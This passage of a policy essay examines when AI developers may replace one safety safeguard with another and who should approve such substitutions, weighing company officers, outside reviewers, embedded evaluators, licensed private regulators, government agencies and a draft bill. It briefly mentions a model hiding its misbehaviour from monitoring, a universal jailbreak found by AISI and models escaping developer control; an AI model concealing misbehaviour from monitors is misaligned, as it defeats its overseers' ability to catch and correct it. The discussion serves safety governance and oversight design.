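The developer could count successful attempts under both the filter and the vetting because the two safeguards addressed the same threat. Suppose instead that it wanted to skip the two-person devices because tests showed that its new model was unusually well aligned, meaning it reliably stayed within the developer's limits. The devices make it less likely that someone steals the model's weights. The tests measure how the model behaves while the developer runs it, so they show very little about what a thief could do with the weights after removing the developer's safeguards.

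In principle, the developer could convert both into expected harm. It would need to estimate the chance of a theft with and without the devices, the chance that a thief would misuse the model, the harm that would follow, and the chance that the model would cause harm without being stolen. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these, so the developer could get almost any answer by changing its guesses. AISI's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards do not offer a common scale either, because they leave out safeguards against model theft.

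Arguments about misuse also usually depend on weight security. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the safeguards will stay in place and that nobody outside the company is likely to remove them, but someone who stole the weights could remove them. A developer therefore cannot use strong filters to make up for weak security.

Monitoring and alignment are easier to compare, since both can prevent a model from taking harmful actions. But when OpenAI described Astra's safeguards, it warned that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. The findings about Astra support this. A model that misbehaves more often gives monitoring more to catch, and if it can also hide its misbehaviour, monitoring becomes less effective, so alignment and monitoring can fail together.

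These problems are a good reason to bar some substitutions in advance, as the FAA does for certain launch requirements. A framework could allow any security measure to replace another that protects equally well against the same thieves, but forbid replacing security with evidence about the model's behaviour. The developer could still, for example, replace its two-person devices with chips that never release the weights. The framework could also forbid replacing adversarial testing with a written argument, because without such tests nobody could check the other substitutions.

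A ban written today may exclude a better alternative developed later, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast. A ban should therefore cover the purpose of a safeguard and leave the particular device open. Bans are also easier to justify where mistakes are permanent. A developer can restore a filter the same day if its replacement is worse, but it cannot get stolen weights back.

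## Who should decide whether a substitute is acceptable?

Bans on certain substitutions settle only the clearest cases. For the rest, someone has to examine the evidence and decide whether to accept the substitute. In the cluster example, the developer's head of security, chief executive or board could decide whether the slow connection, the cages and the bag searches are good enough, or an outside firm, a government agency or a court could.

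An ideal adjudicator would have no stake in the outcome. It would know enough to ask practical questions, such as what happens to the bag searches at a shift change, and it would see all the evidence, including the tests that went badly. It would have the power to refuse, and it would decide quickly, because a ruling is useless if it comes after the devices arrive. It would also be accountable to someone who could make it explain its mistakes. No candidate has all these qualities. The head of security knows the cluster best but has an interest in keeping it running. A government official may have no such interest but has never seen the cluster.

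### Company insiders

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They do so after the company's experts have assessed the risks and drafted the Risk Report, and colleagues have looked for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards, and have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic would therefore need their approval if its reason for going ahead was largely what its competitors are doing, but not if it replaced a safeguard with another that the two officers consider just as good.

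The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees its implementation and receives reports of breaches. The officer has many ways to stop a substitute they distrust but faces few obstacles if they favour one. As a check, staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could notice a poor substitute and object.

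At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, because OpenAI's framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who often recommends against a launch may not be reappointed.

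Google's framework gives this decision to internal governance bodies. Its February 2025 edition named three that might make the decision, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council.

The best argument for letting company insiders decide is that they have full access to the relevant information and can act within hours. If testers broke a filter on a Friday evening, insiders could replace it that night, while an outside body might not meet until the following week. Few outsiders understand the systems as well, and none faces the practical consequences of a bad choice in the same way.

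But insiders also face the consequences of refusing a substitute. A chief executive who rejects one may have to delay a product and explain the delay to investors, while most of the harm from a bad approval would fall on people outside the company. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict when they reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA. Directors are further from the daily pressure, but they usually learn about a safeguard from the executives who want to replace it.

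A company can also reorganise the people who advise it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and then added OpenAI's denial. The company said that the team still existed and that the leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different senior staff now handle different subjects. This division may work well for assessing a new biology filter, but a proposal to relax security because monitoring has improved affects several subjects at once, so somebody has to assess it as a whole.

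### Outside reviewers without a veto

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and, in its public version, omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request a review of any report. Anthropic also goes beyond the minimum, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) counts several METR reviews of its Risk Reports over the previous year.

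Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family members, partners or housemates who work there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also wants reviewers with a reason to be candid, which excludes a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. The policy leaves unclear whether an ordinary fee counts as a financial interest.

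Reviewers get the report within a week after the board does, with only legally required redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions, and can recommend further safeguards. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them.

The reviewers cannot reject a substitute. By the time they receive the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, so the reviewers' comments may appear five weeks or more after the decision. If they concluded that a new filter was weaker than the old one, Anthropic could still keep the new one. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board sees the report, which would at least give the directors an independent opinion.

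This kind of review takes little of the developer's time and gives the public an informed critic. It would work best when the company fears embarrassment, and worst once the company has released the model and customers depend on it.

The roughly annual procedural review could confirm that the right officers approved a substitute and that Anthropic reported it on time, but not that the substitute worked. Checking procedure alone would not be enough, since Grenfell's cladding burned even though the British Board of Agrément had certified it.

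OpenAI's framework makes outside involvement optional. If the company decides that a model needs deeper testing or that the model's safeguards need a stress test, it will work with third parties when suitable ones are available. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside reviewer who reads a finished report sees what the company chose to write down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should instead work inside the company with the same access as employees. It points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, so an evaluator judging a substitute control needs to see how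 it is carried out. A written plan for bag searches may be excellent, but an evaluator has to stand by the door to learn whether the guard searches every bag. Apollo Research sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. METR will publish its results but has no veto. Publication can still have an effect. A METR report in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation.

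Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company, but a partner investing that much has a strong reason to keep the relationship friendly. Anthropic accepts this concern in principle and thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). No such fund exists yet, so the choice for now may be between evaluators paid by developers and very few evaluators.

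OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

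A developer can control much of an outside assessment without dictating its conclusion. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of the report, can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and gives an unredacted version to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review management's decisions, but only the board can reverse them, so the full findings reach people who can ask for a substitute to be refused.

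Apollo Research also cannot publish anything it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the logs were missing, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

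In September Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

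Companies should soon have more evaluators. The six that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet on compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the job of approving or refusing a particular substitute.

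### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where the weaknesses are. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors. The firings followed a dispute that partly concerned contact with an evaluator.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job.

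Both sides could be partly right. An evaluator needs information that a company considers sensitive, so a researcher could help the evaluator and break a confidentiality rule with the same message. Outsiders cannot judge the case from the public accounts, which do not establish what the researchers disclosed or what they had permission to disclose.

Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. In the cluster example, the guards' supervisor may know that they stop searching bags when a queue forms. An evaluator needs to hear this, but the supervisor may keep quiet if talking to evaluators could get someone fired. Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff report suspected breaches internally, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do, but a right to report internally does not by itself allow staff to answer an evaluator's questions.

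Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI deals with this by listing the employees who may speak to Apollo's staff. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though they can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Listed employees know they are allowed to talk, but the company chooses whom the evaluator hears first. A better rule might let any employee discuss any safeguard under assessment and require the evaluator to keep genuine secrets confidential.

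### Private bodies with a public licence

Some people want to give private evaluators an official role. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that did its job badly. The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was similar. It would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

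Private bodies are attractive because they can pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer, and can change their tests faster than a legislature can change a statute. A licence could also give them the power to refuse a substitute, which METR and Transluce lack.

The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, much as cladding manufacturers chose and paid their own certifiers. A government could revoke that regulator's licence, but it would need its own experts to notice the leniency. The scheme would be safer if a public body assigned each developer a regulator, though this would remove some of the competition that the scheme's supporters value.

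Anthropic wants third parties, which could be public or private, to judge developers' safety arguments. It suggests that, in the shorter term, auditors or standards organisations might review the arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary agreement.

### Government agencies

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of any existing candidate because it has the Commission's enforcement powers behind it, so it does not rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines, so the office has to defend its decisions before judges.

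The office may decide too late, because a company that takes its own route under Article 55(2) does not have to wait for an answer. The office is also responsible for many companies and subjects, and it may not have anyone who knows how a particular cluster handles model weights. Its power to appoint experts could help if it finds suitable people who do not already work for the companies.

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, test models by agreement with the developers. When the two governments set up these institutes, they gave neither the statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release.

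The institutes are good candidates for technical judges. They can draw on government knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators are unlikely to have, and AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. But AISI had no legal power to make OpenAI wait when a configuration problem kept it from checking the company's fix.

Parliament or Congress could give the institutes that power, but it would have drawbacks. Developers now invite the institutes to run tests partly because a bad result does not automatically stop a release, and they might share less with a tester that could stop one. An institute that had approved a safeguard might also be slow to admit later that its own tests had missed something. The UK government gave a similar reason for keeping product certification separate from its new construction regulator.

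### Anthropic's draft bill and its rival

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce but would not need a licence, and they would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

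Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a judge in Washington, D.C. would decide.

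There is a serious case for letting a court decide. An official who could block any model might use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. A judge has no stake in the market, hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Requiring strong evidence also seems fair when an order could suddenly take a product away from millions of people. Requiring evaluators to register, but not to hold a licence, would let new ones start work sooner, when few organisations have the necessary skills.

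But the test would hardly ever apply to substitutes. Suppose the developer's cages and bag searches left a 3% yearly chance of theft, compared with 1% for the devices. The substitute would triple the risk, but the government could not easily show that a disaster was imminent. By the time it could, a thief might already have the weights, and blocking the model would not bring them back. The draft also reverses the usual burden of proof. The government would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its substitute is safe.

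The rules for evaluators have gaps too. An evaluator can be registered without being competent. Even if an evaluator's fee does not depend on the result, the developer can still hire someone else next time. If the 72-hour reporting period starts when an assessment ends, an evaluator that finds a grave danger in the first week of a three-month study might have no duty to report it until the study is over.

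The main rival to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker and argues that it might even make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June. After other safety advocates objected, it agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

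The draft also falls short of Anthropic's own policy, which recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Nobody would do this under the draft, because the evaluators could only report a danger and the judge would consider only whether that danger was imminent.

### Dividing the decision

No candidate has all the qualities of a good adjudicator, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer would apply, an independent expert would assess the application, and a public body would decide. That body would publish its decision, which would expire on a set date and be open to appeal. Organisations have already proposed or used each part of this process.

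| Part of the design | Who has proposed or used it |
|---|---|
| The developer applies and has to prove its case | The FAA, the NRC and OSHA use this rule |
| An independent expert assesses the evidence | The NTSB proposed it for new aircraft technology, and AISI for AI safeguards |
| The expert needs a public licence | Clark and Hadfield proposed it for private regulators |
| The money comes from a common fund or the government | Anthropic prefers this to paying its own evaluators |
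| An outside body decides whether the argument is adequate | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| The decision is public | The FAA publishes its equivalence memos; AISI sees value in publishing justifications, with redactions |
| The decision expires | ACUS recommends announcing how long a waiver lasts; OSHA limits its temporary variances |
| Somebody can appeal | American building codes provide boards of appeals |

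In the cluster example, the developer might apply on 10 January. It would identify the promise it cannot keep, the thefts the devices were meant to prevent, and the result of every test of the substitute, including the bad ones. Reporting every result matters because Arconic and Boeing both withheld unfavourable ones.

The public body would then choose an assessor from a licensed list and pay the fee from a levy on all large developers, so the developer could neither pick a lenient assessor nor threaten to hire a different one. The assessor would visit without warning, try to carry disks past the guard at a busy shift change, and talk to technicians without their managers in the room. If the guard missed 2 of 20 disks, the assessor would report that, along with any assumptions in the application that lacked evidence.

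The public body might approve the substitute in February on condition that the developer installed a metal detector and repeated the test. The approval would end on 31 May. If the devices were late again, the developer would have to make a new case, and the body could renew the approval only once. The body would publish which promise the developer could not keep, what replaced it and until when, but not the guard's timetable.

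The developer could appeal against the metal detector. Its employees should be able to appeal against the approval, because they may know that the searches are worse than the assessor found, and outsiders would have trouble appealing without the confidential details. Like a building board, the appeal body could decide that officials had misjudged a substitute, but it could not waive the requirement.

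Approval by a public body takes weeks, while an attacker may break a filter in an afternoon. An emergency rule could let a developer replace a failing safeguard at once and apply for approval within three days, and the body could revoke the change. Routine changes are harder to accommodate because developers release new models every few weeks and adjust their filters even more often. A body that had to approve every adjustment would either delay useful repairs or approve each one without reviewing it. It would do better to require advance approval only where a mistake would be permanent, as with stolen weights, or where the model has reached a developer's highest threshold. For other changes, prompt public notice might be enough.

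A public body would also collect the security details of every large developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It could reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at developers' offices instead of keeping copies. Political pressure may be a greater problem, because a government that wants its companies to win an AI race has a reason to approve weak safeguards. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make such approvals easier to notice but would not prevent them.

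The United States has no federal body with the power to make such decisions, but a developer could adopt part of the design now. It could promise in its framework that it won't replace certain security measures until an outside assessor has reported and an independent committee of its board has voted, and that it will publish the result with an end date. The developer could later remove this promise, but if the promise was in the framework it uses to comply with California's SB 53, it would have to keep the promise until then and publish a justification for removing it.
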